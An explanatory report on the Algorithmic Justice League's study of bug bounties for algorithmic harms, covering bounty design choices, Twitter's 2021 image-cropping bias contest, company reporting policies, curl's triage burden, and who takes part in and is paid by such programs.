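# The Algorithmic Justice League's recommendations for programs that report algorithmic harms

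## The report and the security practice it draws on

A bug bounty program is a standing offer or contest in which an organization pays outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within stated rules. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, launched the first one in 1995, according to ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms*. By 2022 hundreds of organizations, including Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense, were paying hackers to report security flaws. In January of that year, Kenway, François and colleagues published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* for the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a US nonprofit that campaigns against bias and other harms in AI. They examined how far bounties could also help find, publicize and remedy algorithmic harm, the injury or unfair treatment that people suffer through the design or use of an automated system. They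 saw a use for bounties in this work, subject to many conditions.

### How a security bug bounty works

Suppose an online shop opens a bounty program. It first sets the scope by publishing rules that list the websites and apps hackers may probe, the kinds of flaw that count, and the reward for each level of severity. A hacker then notices that changing one digit in the web address of an order page brings up a stranger's order, including their name and home address. She writes down the steps that reproduce the flaw and sends them to the shop in confidence, either directly or through a bounty platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs programs for clients. Ellis and Stevens report in *Bounty Everything*, based on their research into hackers' working lives, that most bounty work goes through such platforms.

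The next step is triage, which means checking, ranking and assigning incoming reports. Somebody at the shop or the platform repeats the hacker's steps, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, judges how much damage it could do and passes it to the right engineers. *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* (Rubinovitz, 2018) described false reports, and the number of people needed to sort them, as possibly the most cited problem with security bounties. The strain on staff has grown since then. Melissa Hathaway argues, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), that AI models now find exploitable flaws by themselves, at a speed and scale that upset the balance between discovery and repair.

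The engineers fix the flaw, and the shop pays the person who reported it. The sum depends on severity, and usually only the first person to report a given flaw is paid. Rubinovitz put the going rate on HackerOne in 2018 at $100 to $1,000 for an average company, while Google paid up to $31,337 for a single flaw. ZDNet reported that Google paid 662 researchers $6.7 million in 2020, or about $10,000 each. The payment is for information about the flaw, and the company decides separately whether to repair it. McGirt and Vanian (2022), in *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*, write only that companies pay the hacker and then "presumably patch the software".

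The last step, which doesn't always happen, is publication. HackerOne's guidelines require the hacker to report the finding confidentially and to allow the company enough time to publish a remedy. The finding may then become public, so that other organizations can look for the same mistake in their own code. It may also stay secret, because platforms typically give the organization whose system was examined the right to keep findings confidential.

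Companies did not always welcome such reports. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) traces bounties and responsible disclosure back to an antagonistic relationship between software vendors and the outsiders who exposed their mistakes. In the economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a bounty program benefits the company in two ways. Some hackers who might have attacked the company report flaws for payment instead, and hackers take on part of the work of protecting it. In the same model, though, a larger crowd of hackers can make a program less attractive to the company that runs it.

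Bug bounties resemble several other arrangements. In a vulnerability disclosure program, an organization accepts reports of flaws, with or without payment; unpaid finders may get public credit or nothing. In a contracted test, often called a penetration test, the organization hires specific people for a specific job and pays them even if they find nothing. An audit examines a system against a standard and reports where it passes as well as where it fails. A bounty cannot show where a system passes, because a lack of reports may mean either that the system is sound or that nobody with the right skills looked. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, recommended that AI developers try bounties for bias and safety, but cautioned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance about any system. Algorithmic Justice League researchers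 have complained that audits of algorithms, too, are popular but poorly defined.

### AJL, the CRASH project and the report

A bias bounty rewards reports of bias in an AI system rather than reports of security flaws. The idea dates from 2018, when Rubinovitz proposed one, as did the legal scholar Elazari Bar On in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded AJL in 2016 while a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. She became known for showing that some facial-analysis software of the late 2010s misclassified Black women about 35 percent of the time and white men about 1 percent of the time. She met Camille François, a researcher who worked on technology and human rights, at a gathering in the Rockefeller Foundation's conference center in Bellagio, Italy. François recalls that they were comparing their work in the library there when they thought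 of a platform that would apply security models such as bug bounties to algorithmic harms. The designer and scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock joined them as the third co-lead.

The project that followed was first called the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty, and the Rockefeller Foundation made a grant under that title. It was later renamed the Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project, which fits its aims better. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Help Prevent, Report, and Redress Algorithmic Harms* proposed to explore audits, education and coordinated disclosure of bias as well as bounties. The team also wanted to build ways for people to report what had happened to them and obtain some recourse.

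The 2022 report came out of this project. Its authors were Josh Kenway, the project's research fellow for bug bounties; Inioluwa Deborah Raji, its research fellow for algorithmic harms; and the three co-leads. They reviewed the literature, studied past and present approaches to vulnerability disclosure, and interviewed practitioners, including the chief executive and chief technology officer of HackerOne and security researchers who ran Hack the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense's bounty program. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) lists three lines of enquiry: how bounties might draw in a community of researchers, help a young field develop its methods, and make industry more transparent and accountable.

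This is a sensible way to learn how bounties run and where they go wrong. It can't establish how much harm a bounty for algorithms would prevent, since almost no such programs existed in 2022. People who sell or manage bounties also have reason to think well of them. The title of Francois and Costanza-Chock's (2022) conference talk on the results, *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, suggests they didn't fully share that favorable view. They also thought that security programs and people who study algorithmic harm should learn from each other.

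Kenway and colleagues sum up their work in five findings:

1. Companies have begun to stretch bounties to socio-technical problems, those that arise between a technology and the people it affects, but without a plan or settled best practice.
2. A bounty is one tool among many, and an organization needs "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them.
3. Research on algorithmic harms needs shared tools and teaching materials, and should not shut out people from beyond computer science.
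4. A diverse body of researchers and community advocates will form only if programs recruit deliberately and pay fairly.
5. People who examine systems from outside need more protection, along with some guarantee of public disclosure.

### Bounties for problems other than security

The first finding rests on a few programs. Google and Facebook invited reports of data abuse, such as an app passing on data it had permission to use, or using it for something else. This doesn't require a break-in, so an ordinary security bounty might well exclude it. Rockstar Games, a video game company, looked for systematic errors in the algorithms that flag players as cheats. Corellium, which sells virtual phones to security researchers, supported a search for mobile software whose privacy protections fell short of what its vendors claimed. Twitter held a contest in 2021 on bias in the tool that cropped users'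 photos.

Rockstar's program comes closer to algorithmic harm than the data abuse programs do, because the software judges a person and the judgment may be false. But a player either cheated or did not, and the company can often check, which makes triage manageable. A reviewer can similarly compare a phone app with its maker's privacy promises, or a developer's conduct with the rules for using data. These programs go beyond security but still have a fairly definite test of whether a report is right.

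Raji found that this test is hard to devise for algorithmic harm. When she presented early results of the AJL research in March 2021, she told ZDNet that the team had trouble defining harm. What counts as harm depends on the people who suffer it, and they may see it differently from the company that built the system.

### Why a harm differs from a bug

AJL gives the hypothetical example of a tenant whom facial recognition software locks out of her home because it performs poorly on Black faces. Something similar could have happened at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex in Brooklyn, where the landlord planned to replace key fobs with facial recognition. Tenants protested, and Buolamwini drew attention to them in testimony to Congress in May 2019. The landlord shelved the plan six months later, so nobody there was locked out.

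The tenant in the illustration knows only that the door did not open. The camera might be dirty, the landlord might have deleted her photo by mistake, or the software might fail more often on faces like hers. She can't tell which, because this kind of bias is a difference in error rates between groups. Seeing it takes many people's results, which the landlord or the vendor holds. Brundage and colleagues give a real example of the same difficulty: a widely used health care algorithm that affected millions of patients had a racial bias that researchers uncovered only through substantial analysis. The hacker at the online shop is in a much better position because she can repeat her finding at will and send the shop the steps.

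The lock may also be working as designed. Suppose the vendor tested its software on 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and it failed to recognize 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. That makes 19 failures in 1,000, or 1.9 percent, which meets a specification of 2 percent. In a building where 70 percent of the tenants have darker skin, the same product would fail to recognize people about 7.3 percent of the time, but an engineer who checked it against its specification would find no bug.

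The Brooklyn tenants objected to errors, but they also did not want anyone to track them and their guests. Better accuracy would not resolve that second objection, because a system that recognized every face would track people more effectively. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) defines harms as adverse lived experiences that follow from a system's deployment and operation in the world. Under that definition, a harm report should cover the decision to install the system at the door as well as the code.

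*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes three responses to a flaw. Patching repairs it, remediation can go further and include taking the system out of service, and mitigation reduces the damage but leaves the flaw in place. It adds that machine learning engineers do not generally make these distinctions. All three responses address the system, and none compensates the tenant for her night in a hotel or the shift she missed. That takes redress, a remedy for the person harmed. Security differs in degree, since a patch does not recover a stolen record either. But a security bounty is most useful before anyone exploits the flaw, when a repair is enough, and many reports of algorithmic harm begin with someone who has already lost something.

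The vendor's motives differ too, because its customer is the landlord rather than the tenant. Raji argued more generally that companies have less reason to respond to reports of bias than to security reports, because the people harmed are often not the ones paying, and that responding may mean redesigning or withdrawing the product. She recalled that Amazon was "incredibly hostile and defensive" when she helped audit its facial recognition software. Elazari Bar On was more hopeful about a market for bias reports, but still expected it to take years before a biased algorithm cost a company as much as a massive data breach.

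The security model still has uses. Researchers who found bias in 2021 often had no better outlet than an article or a tweet that might go viral, and Raji thought a formal process with clear priorities and public results would make their work more credible to companies. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) still described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues also saw a case for paying for a report when no fix is ready, since accurate warnings are useful to a system's users. The tenant's report, however, has to go further than the shop's bug report did. AJL planned for CRASH to route each report to someone who could act on it, such as a journalist, lawyer, community organizer or public interest technologist.

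## The design choices, tested on Twitter's 2021 contest

Anyone who sets up a program for reporting algorithmic harms must decide whose systems people may examine, who may take part, what they earn and what they may publish. Kenway and colleagues sort these decisions into seven design levers, which they offer as guidance. The levers come from security. François and Costanza-Chock called them a typology of security programs in their conference talk. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reprints the set, and the table below puts it in plainer words.

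| Design lever | Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target entities | Voluntary | The program accepts only reports about organizations that have agreed to receive them. |
| | Adversarial | The program also accepts reports about organizations that have not agreed. |
| Compensation | Non-monetary | Researchers receive no money for their findings, though they may gain in other ways. |
| | Bounties | An organization or platform pays for each finding within the rules, but generally not for one it already knows about. |
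| | Contract | Researchers do a specific job for a limited time and earn the same whatever they find. |
| | Employment | Researchers have a permanent salaried job, with the usual benefits, and do wide-ranging research. |
| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure | Finders may publish after a set time without the target organization's approval. |
| | Coordinated disclosure | Finder and target organization agree on what to publish and when. |
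| | Non-disclosure | Finders may not publish what they found. |
| Participation | Public | Any researcher may take part. |
| | Private | Only researchers with an invitation may take part. |
| Program management | Platform-managed | Reports go through a bounty platform's portal, and the platform provides related services. |
| | Mixed | The organization hires a platform for some tasks and does the rest itself. |
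| | Self-managed | The organization receives reports directly, checks them and verifies the repairs. |
| Duration | Ongoing | The program accepts reports continuously, on a changing range of systems. |
| | Time-limited | The program accepts reports on specified systems for a limited period. |
| Scope and access | Constrained to expansive | Scope runs from a few systems or kinds of flaw to all of them. |
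| | Closed box to open box | Access runs from what the public can see to extra documents, code or contact with staff. |

### What changes with each setting

In a voluntary program, the organization being examined cooperates and can supply access, answer questions and repair the system. But an organization that expects bad news can decline to join. The tenant's landlord and the lock's vendor would have had little reason to sign up. An adversarial program could accept her report anyway, but someone else would have to fund the program, and its investigators would have no inside access and less legal protection.

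Unpaid programs cost little but shut out people who can't afford to work for free. With a bounty, the organization pays only for results, so the finder bears the risk of a fruitless search. Ellis and Stevens describe bounty work as piecework without the job security of regular security staff. Contracts and salaries remove that risk but cost more per person, so the same budget pays for fewer points of view. An employee may also hesitate to embarrass their employer.

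Opening a program to the public brings in people who have experienced the harm themselves, along with more mistaken and duplicate reports. Limiting it to invited participants keeps the numbers manageable and lets the organization vet people before showing them anything confidential, but the invitations are likely to go to people the organizer already knows.

A bounty platform already has staff, registered hackers and a payment system, and Kucenko and colleagues note that it can mediate disputes. But its clients are the organizations being examined. Kenway and colleagues argue that this tends to make the platform favor those clients in its decisions, for example on whether a report may become public. An organization that runs its own program keeps control but has to find and train people to triage reports.

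A short contest has a predictable cost and draws attention to one system, but nobody receives reports after it closes, and the system may change later. A permanent program can take those reports, but it needs a permanent budget and staff.

According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, many companies with bug bounties limit them to selected systems. This lets reviewers learn what a good report looks like, but people harmed by other systems have no way to report it. Closed-box testers may see enough to show that a harm exists. Open-box access makes it much easier to measure how often the harm happens and find its cause, but it exposes code or data that the organization may want to keep secret.

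Delayed full disclosure gives the organization time to fix the problem but no power to block publication. Coordinated disclosure lets the organization and the person reporting the harm withhold details that could hurt someone, though the organization can also use it to stall. A cautious company will join most readily under non-disclosure, but then the people affected aren't informed.

These choices constrain one another. A company that shows secret code to outsiders will probably invite only people it has vetted and ask them to keep quiet, so open-box access often goes with private participation and non-disclosure. Hiring a platform can also limit what finders publish. Albert warns in *Everything Old Is New Again* that the confidentiality terms of managed programs can stop finders from ever publishing. A broad scope is hard to combine with large bounties, because the organization can't predict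 how many it will owe.

### How Twitter set the levers

Twitter already knew that its image-cropping tool was biased when it opened the contest. The tool used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture, and cropped the preview around that point. Users discovered in 2020 that it chose white faces over Black ones. In its later account of the contest, Twitter said its own analysis had confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021 the company began to show standard photos uncropped on phones.

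Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, then won approval for a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Her team had about four weeks to plan it, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

Twitter ran the contest on its own system, so the target had consented. The scope was a single algorithm, and access was open box. In its announcement, Twitter (2021) offered entrants the model and the code that produced the crop. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between July 30 and August 6. Management was mixed. HackerOne received the entries and paid the prizes, while Twitter set the challenge and recruited four judges. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, where a bias report would count as "Not Applicable".

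Kucenko and colleagues classify the contest's publication terms as delayed full disclosure, and several entrants put their work online. Five entries won a total of $7,000: $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries. These prizes fit the "bounties" setting only loosely, because a contest can leave a valid report unrewarded. About 25 participants won no prize.

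The open-box access let people find more. mattjdavis, in *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, put words from two languages side by side in one image and checked which word the model preferred. The entry covered 66 pairs of languages, with at least 500 images for some analyses and up to 5,000 for others. An ordinary user would have had to post thousands of pictures to do the same. The short deadline, however, limited how much people could test. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, used a collection of household photos covering 1,046 topics, such as toothbrushes and front doors, but had time to test only 31.

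### What the entrants found

A doctoral student in computer science won first prize by showing that the model favored slim, young and light-skinned faces. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported that other winners found the model tended to crop out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs and favored Latin script over Arabic.

The entries that won no prize covered a wider range of problems. mattjdavis found that the model preferred Latin script to most others. Because words are longer in some languages, a second test used nonsense words of equal width, and the preference remained, although Tamil also did well. Verő paired photos from the poorest and richest quarters of the households in the collection. The model preferred the rooms of the poor and the belongings of the rich, perhaps because it favored clutter in rooms and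 shiny surfaces and logos on objects. Gupta, in *Twitter Bias Hackathon*, found that in some sports photos the model favored spectators or billboards over the athletes. cyberqueenmeg (2021), in *Twitter Algorithmic Bias*, reported that badly cropped pictures harmed small businesses economically.

Twitter's own analysis had covered race and gender, so the contest added to what the company knew. But these findings mostly describe what the model favored, and entrants had to argue how much harm that caused. The first-prize winner also cautioned that many algorithmic harms come from how companies design their products, not from bugs.

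### How the judges ranked one harm against another

Each entrant had to describe the harm and the methods, supply code that reproduced the harm and propose a grade. The first part of the grade depended on the kind of harm. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more points than reputational, psychological or economic harm. Harm from ordinary photos earned more than harm that required doctored photos. Multipliers then raised the score for severity, the number of users affected, likelihood, justification, clarity and creativity. For doctored photos, ease of attack replaced likelihood.

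Verő proposed a grade for the entry, claiming 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for reputational harm, 63 in all. Verő then added up five multipliers, each between 1.0 and 1.5, to get 6.3, and multiplied 63 by 6.3 for a score of 396.9. Using the same method, mattjdavis scored the language finding at 93 points if classed as "erasure", or 124 if classed as "ex-nomination", which means treating one group as the human norm.

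In a case study of the contest, Kenway and colleagues objected that the multiplier for the number of users affected discourages people from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. In an invented example, a severe harm earns 20 points and a milder one earns 10, and judges multiply by 1 if a few thousand people are affected and by 3 if several million are. The severe harm to a small group then scores 20, while the milder harm to a large group scores 30. An entrant with one week to compete for the prize would do better to study the large group.

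Twitter's weights seem to have varied much less. Suppose two findings each earn 20 points for stereotyping, and their multipliers for likelihood, justification and clarity add up to 3.8. One harm is severe (1.2) but affects few people (1.0), and the other is mild (1.0) but affects everyone (1.3). By the entrants' method, the mild harm still scores higher, but only slightly, with 20 × 6.1 = 122 points against 20 × 6.0 = 120 for the severe one.

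The choice of category mattered far more. mattjdavis's finding gained a third more points under a different category, and Verő's scored so high mainly by claiming four kinds of harm for one pattern. This strengthens another of Kenway and colleagues' complaints, that Twitter had not defined its terms clearly or justified its weights for different harms. These scores were the entrants' own, and the judges may have corrected them. Outsiders cannot check, because Twitter did not publish the winning entries' scores. Kenway and colleagues called this "a missed opportunity for transparency" and thought it would discourage others from adopting the scoring system.

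They also pointed out that the people who first raised the problem received neither money nor recognition. An ongoing bounty with a broad enough scope could have paid them. But Twitter's users had complained publicly months before the contest opened, and its rules asked for a substantial new contribution beyond what Twitter had already published. A company that opens a contest in response to public complaints could avoid this unfairness by reserving a prize for the people who complained.

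Kenway and colleagues saw "potentially wide-reaching value" in the contest but considered the algorithm a safe one to test, since its faults were already known and Twitter had partly withdrawn it. The code was also public, so Twitter gave away no secrets. A safe target was reasonable for a team with four weeks to plan, but it makes the contest weak evidence of what a company would do with a system that it depends on and has not yet admitted is faulty.

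### What the list leaves out

None of the seven levers covers the contest's scoring rules. Scope determines which reports count, but not how much proof a report needs or which of two valid reports deserves more money. Security programs can largely rely on severity ratings for these decisions, which may be why a list drawn from those programs omits scoring. Chowdhury found the rubric the hardest part of the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

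In the first half of 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities encountered the same gap when it studied AI safety bounties, which pay people for showing that an AI model can behave dangerously. It considered all of AJL's levers and added others, including the size of the prize and whether testing comes before or after release. It judged that the most important choices were the criteria for winning a prize, who manages the program and how much access participants get.

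Many of the remaining choices follow from the prize criteria. If a participant must show that a model has a specific dangerous ability that earlier testers missed, few will succeed, so the organizer can afford a large prize. Rethink Priorities suggested up to $1 million. If a panel rewards any problem it considers worth fixing, many entries may qualify, and the suggested maximum is $10,000. This ranking comes from interviews and the author's judgment, since there were hardly any programs to compare.

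OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 gives it some support. Like Twitter's contest, OpenAI's had a consenting target, a deadline, prizes and a panel of judges. But it asked for feedback that was new or helped OpenAI understand risks, a much looser request than Twitter's demand for code and a documented method. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's setup and would in future require a set of examples that pointed to one specific problem.

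The two contests also differed in access, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the criteria. Still, a planner who set only the seven levers would not know what to ask of entrants or how to choose among them. Prize criteria should be an eighth lever, especially for algorithmic harm, where people disagree about what is severe. Kenway and colleagues examined Twitter's rubric closely in their case study, so they evidently saw its importance, though their list omits prize criteria.

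### What AI companies accept now

Twitter hoped to set a precedent, but when Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found no other company that had held a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Most companies that take reports about AI do so through their security programs. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and tracked changes to them until August 2025. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty program, and 36 percent had no public channel for reports. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

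Those 48 companies agree about flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Their policies listed unauthorized access to data as in scope nine times and never as out of scope, and theft of a model as in scope nine times and out of scope once. The companies agree much less about what a model tells its users. Their policies listed harmful or insecure output as in scope ten times and out of scope twelve times, and false statements by a model as in scope once and out of scope six times.

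This count has no separate category for discrimination. Piao and colleagues mention bias only as an example of the issues for which companies introduced new bounty prices in 2024, so at least some reports of bias could earn money. Elsewhere, a discriminatory answer would presumably count as harmful output, where a report has about an even chance of being in scope.

The reasons companies give for exclusions would also rule out many reports of discrimination. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, and five said nobody could reproduce it reliably. Suppose a chatbot writes slightly weaker job references for people with Nigerian names. The wording changes every time, so one reference proves little. Even if someone compared hundreds, the company could reply that its security was intact. Amazon's policy similarly describes some problems with AI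 output as having "no clear application security impact".

Companies may still accept a report that earns no bounty. Google has a dedicated channel for abuse risks, and some companies take AI reports through a separate, unpaid route. In June 2026, the HackerOne policy of X (formerly Twitter) directed certain issues outside its bounty to a safety address at the AI company xAI.

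## Who reports, who is paid and who acts on the reports

A company that accepts reports of discrimination still needs people who will send them and staff who can act on them. Kenway and colleagues recommend that programs recruit and keep a diverse community that includes advocates from outside computer science, pay people fairly, and build the "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them throughout a product's life. These three recommendations depend on each other, because people will drop out if they can't afford to work unpaid or if nobody answers their reports.

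### The person harmed, the advocate and the paid hunter

The tenant locked out by the facial recognition system knows when it happened and how it affected her, but not why. She needs access to her home, then compensation, and perhaps a promise that her landlord won't learn who complained. In another of the Algorithmic Justice League's examples, a trans woman stays in prison awaiting trial after a biased risk assessment tool rates her as risky, and she may never find out how the tool produced that rating. Some people might not even realize that an algorithm has harmed them, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*.

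An advocate might be a tenant organizer, a social worker or a public defender. Advocates hear from many people, so they can notice the same problem recurring. They know which office handles a complaint, and people may tell them things they wouldn't type into a company's web form. Advocates need paid time for this work and a contact at the company who will answer.

A paid bug hunter knows how to test a system but may not know which failures matter to tenants. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters what attracts and deters them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Hunters most valued money and the chance to learn, and cared little about reputation. Their main complaints were slow or missing replies and disputes over how programs graded their findings. The study covers only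 people who already hunt bugs, so it can't show what would attract a tenant organizer.

Security bounty hunters can work without help from the people a flaw affects. The hacker at the online shop, for example, could find, prove and report the flaw without speaking to any of the customers whose addresses she could see. But someone testing the lock needs the tenants to explain what goes wrong at the door. The Algorithmic Justice League therefore has good reason to warn against "unduly elevating technical skills" when building a community.

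### One report from intake to redress

Suppose the tenant reports the lockout to a program that covers her lock. At intake, a staff member writes down the date, the door and what she lost, without asking her to explain the cause or supply code. They also ask whether she can get in tonight and, if she agrees, call the landlord for a key. They store her name separately from her account of what happened.

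To triage the report, the staff member next asks for the lock's records. If the landlord deleted her photo by mistake, he can restore it in minutes. If the camera captured her face clearly and the software still rejected her, the program looks for similar reports and pays someone to test the lock on a wide range of faces. A hunter is most useful for this testing, and a bounty could pay for it.

The program then sends the results to several people. The vendor's engineers receive the error rates. The landlord must decide whether to provide a backup key or remove the lock. A lawyer considers whether the tenant has a discrimination claim, and an organizer takes up the tenants' objection to being tracked.

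A bounty alone leaves out most of this because it pays only for the finding. If the tenant were the first to report the problem, she might receive $500 for her information, regardless of her hotel bill. If the same lock shut out her neighbor the next day, the neighbor would get nothing because her report would be a duplicate.

Redress has to come from someone with the money or authority to provide it, such as a landlord, a vendor or a court. A reporting program usually can't order anyone to pay, but it could require companies that join to answer each injured person by a deadline and to set aside money for compensation.

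### Why a duplicate report matters

Security programs reject duplicates because the engineers already know from the first report what to fix. But the neighbor who reports the same problem as the tenant has suffered a loss of her own, and her report helps show whether the lock fails one group more often than another. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many individual experiences only make sense when combined, yet many reporting systems don't combine them and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

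Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical method for combining reports. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If darker-skinned tenants make up 20 percent of the people who use a brand of lock but send 50 percent of the reports, they send (50/20) ÷ (50/80) = 4 times as many reports per person as other tenants.

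Reports arrive over months, so the program will want to check the figures repeatedly, but repeating an ordinary significance test raises the risk of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the total risk below a chosen limit, and correct for testing many groups at once. They tried the method on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

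But a difference in reports is not yet a difference in harm, because:

reports per person = rate of harm × chance that a person harmed reports it

If darker-skinned tenants are twice as likely as others to report a lockout, the fourfold gap in reports reflects only a twofold gap in lockouts. If they are half as likely to report one, perhaps because they fear the landlord, the real gap is eightfold. The method needs a reliable count of who uses the locks and an assumption about how much willingness to report can differ between groups. The program must also ask people which groups they belong to, and some will not want to say. The method works better for locks than for hidden risk scores, because people can't report a harm they haven't noticed.

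### What it costs to read the reports

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and printers, shows how much work triage can require. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, opened a bounty program on HackerOne in 2019. In *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a study of open-source software, Ellis and Bollampalli report that he was very pleased with the bounty program, which found more flaws than curl's security audits had, at a far lower cost. By January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

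A security team of seven long-time maintainers had to assess the reports. At one point, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, 65.3 percent of the reports did not describe a bug. For years, a little over 15 percent described real security flaws. In 2025, as people sent in more and more convincing nonsense written by AI, that share fell below 5 percent, so the team had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from six or seven.

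According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

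The maintainers soon regretted moving to GitHub. They wanted to keep each report private at first and publish it later even if it was wrong, to label AI-written reports, and to discuss a case without the reporter seeing the discussion. GitHub's system couldn't do all this, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. In *curl security moves again* (2026), the project noted that far fewer reports were arriving. But it had dropped the bounty and changed platforms at the same time, so it couldn't tell which change had reduced the number.

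Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* reports that the volume doubled again after curl returned to HackerOne. This time about 15 or 16 percent of reports were real, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. The maintainers had less nonsense to reject but many more flaws to fix. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets people report less serious flaws directly on GitHub, and since October 2026 the project has handled these in public so that others can help assess them.

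A program for algorithmic harm should expect the same pressure, whether or not it pays bounties, and could not copy most of curl's defenses. A maintainer can often expose a false bug report by running the code, but disproving an invented lockout may take several phone calls and the landlord's records. Publicly shaming people who file false reports would frighten away people with real complaints, and publishing reports could identify those people to their landlords.

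The program will therefore need paid staff. Django, another open-source project, uses a few contractors to sort incoming security reports so that its volunteers can work on the problems that interest them. Hiring a bounty platform doesn't remove all the work. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, based on interviews with 13 managers of bounty programs, identifies four kinds of coordination that the client must still do, such as attracting good hackers.

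Staff who confirm a harm also need someone to pass the report to. Security teams use a "secure development lifecycle", which builds security work into each stage of making and maintaining a product. AJL wants work on algorithmic harm to be built in the same way. For a face-recognition lock, the vendor would test it on a balanced range of faces before selling it, the landlord would arrange a backup key before installing it, and the vendor would use later reports to improve the tests for the next version.

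Ellis and Bollampalli warn that companies without such a process may fix one bug after another and never address the cause. They advise projects to add bounties last, after investing in maintenance. That is good advice for bias bounties too, but a company shouldn't wait that long to open a basic channel for complaints, because its product may already be harming people.

### Why most bounty work is unpaid

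Ellis and Stevens's report drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to SIWPS, the Columbia University institute that announced its joint launch with AJL's report. The bounty workers described programs that seem willing to include a diverse workforce but deny it the access that regular security staff have. The conditions for payment also vary greatly between companies.

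Ellis and Bollampalli, who build on those interviews, point out that hackers earn nothing for the hours they spend on dead ends, duplicates and reports outside the rules. Suppose ten people each spend 20 hours examining a system, two of them find the same flaw, and the company pays $500 to whoever reported it first. That person earns $25 an hour, but the ten average only $2.50. If the company rejects a report, the hacker has few ways to appeal.

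Bug bounty payments are often small. HackerOne had paid over $300 million for more than 400,000 valid reports by late 2023, an average of roughly $750 each. A few very large rewards raise that average, and Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* put most bounties closer to $200 than $2,000.

Many hackers still like working for bounties. They choose their own hours, some live in countries where a bounty buys more, and some use the work to start a career. But a hacker can offer the same skills to hundreds of companies, while a tenant organizer knows the buildings of one city. Much of the organizer's work is listening to people and earning their trust, which rarely produces a finding that a bounty would reward.

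A contract would pay a tester for the hours she spends testing. Ellis and Bollampalli note that companies may dislike paying the same for a test that finds two flaws as for one that finds a dozen. But a careful test for algorithmic harm is worth paying for even if it finds no difference between groups, and a tester on a fixed fee has less reason to exaggerate. Salaries suit the people who triage reports, because that work is continuous.

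The Algorithmic Justice League describes compensation in many security programs as "ranging from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". A fairer program would pay people by the hour to describe their experiences, hire advocates and testers on contract, and reserve bounties for unexpected discoveries. It would handle redress separately from these payments, because a tenant who is harmed loses just as much whether or not her report is new.

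### Who wins bias bounties

Kucenko and colleagues looked for programs that paid outsiders to report bias in AI. During one week in November 2024, one of the researchers searched Google, Google Scholar and two academic databases for material in English. The search turned up five organizers, all American.

| Organizer | Year | What participants did | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Looked for harm caused by an image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
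| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Built a model to label faces by skin tone, age and perceived gender | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | Looked for discriminatory answers from a chatbot | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Tested clients' language models in private contests | Varied |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Entered three contests, on chatbot output, extremist images and tree planting | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

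The field is even narrower than the table suggests because its organizers overlap. The founders of Bias Buccaneers had organized Twitter's contest, and Rumman Chowdhury, whose team ran it, leads Humane Intelligence.

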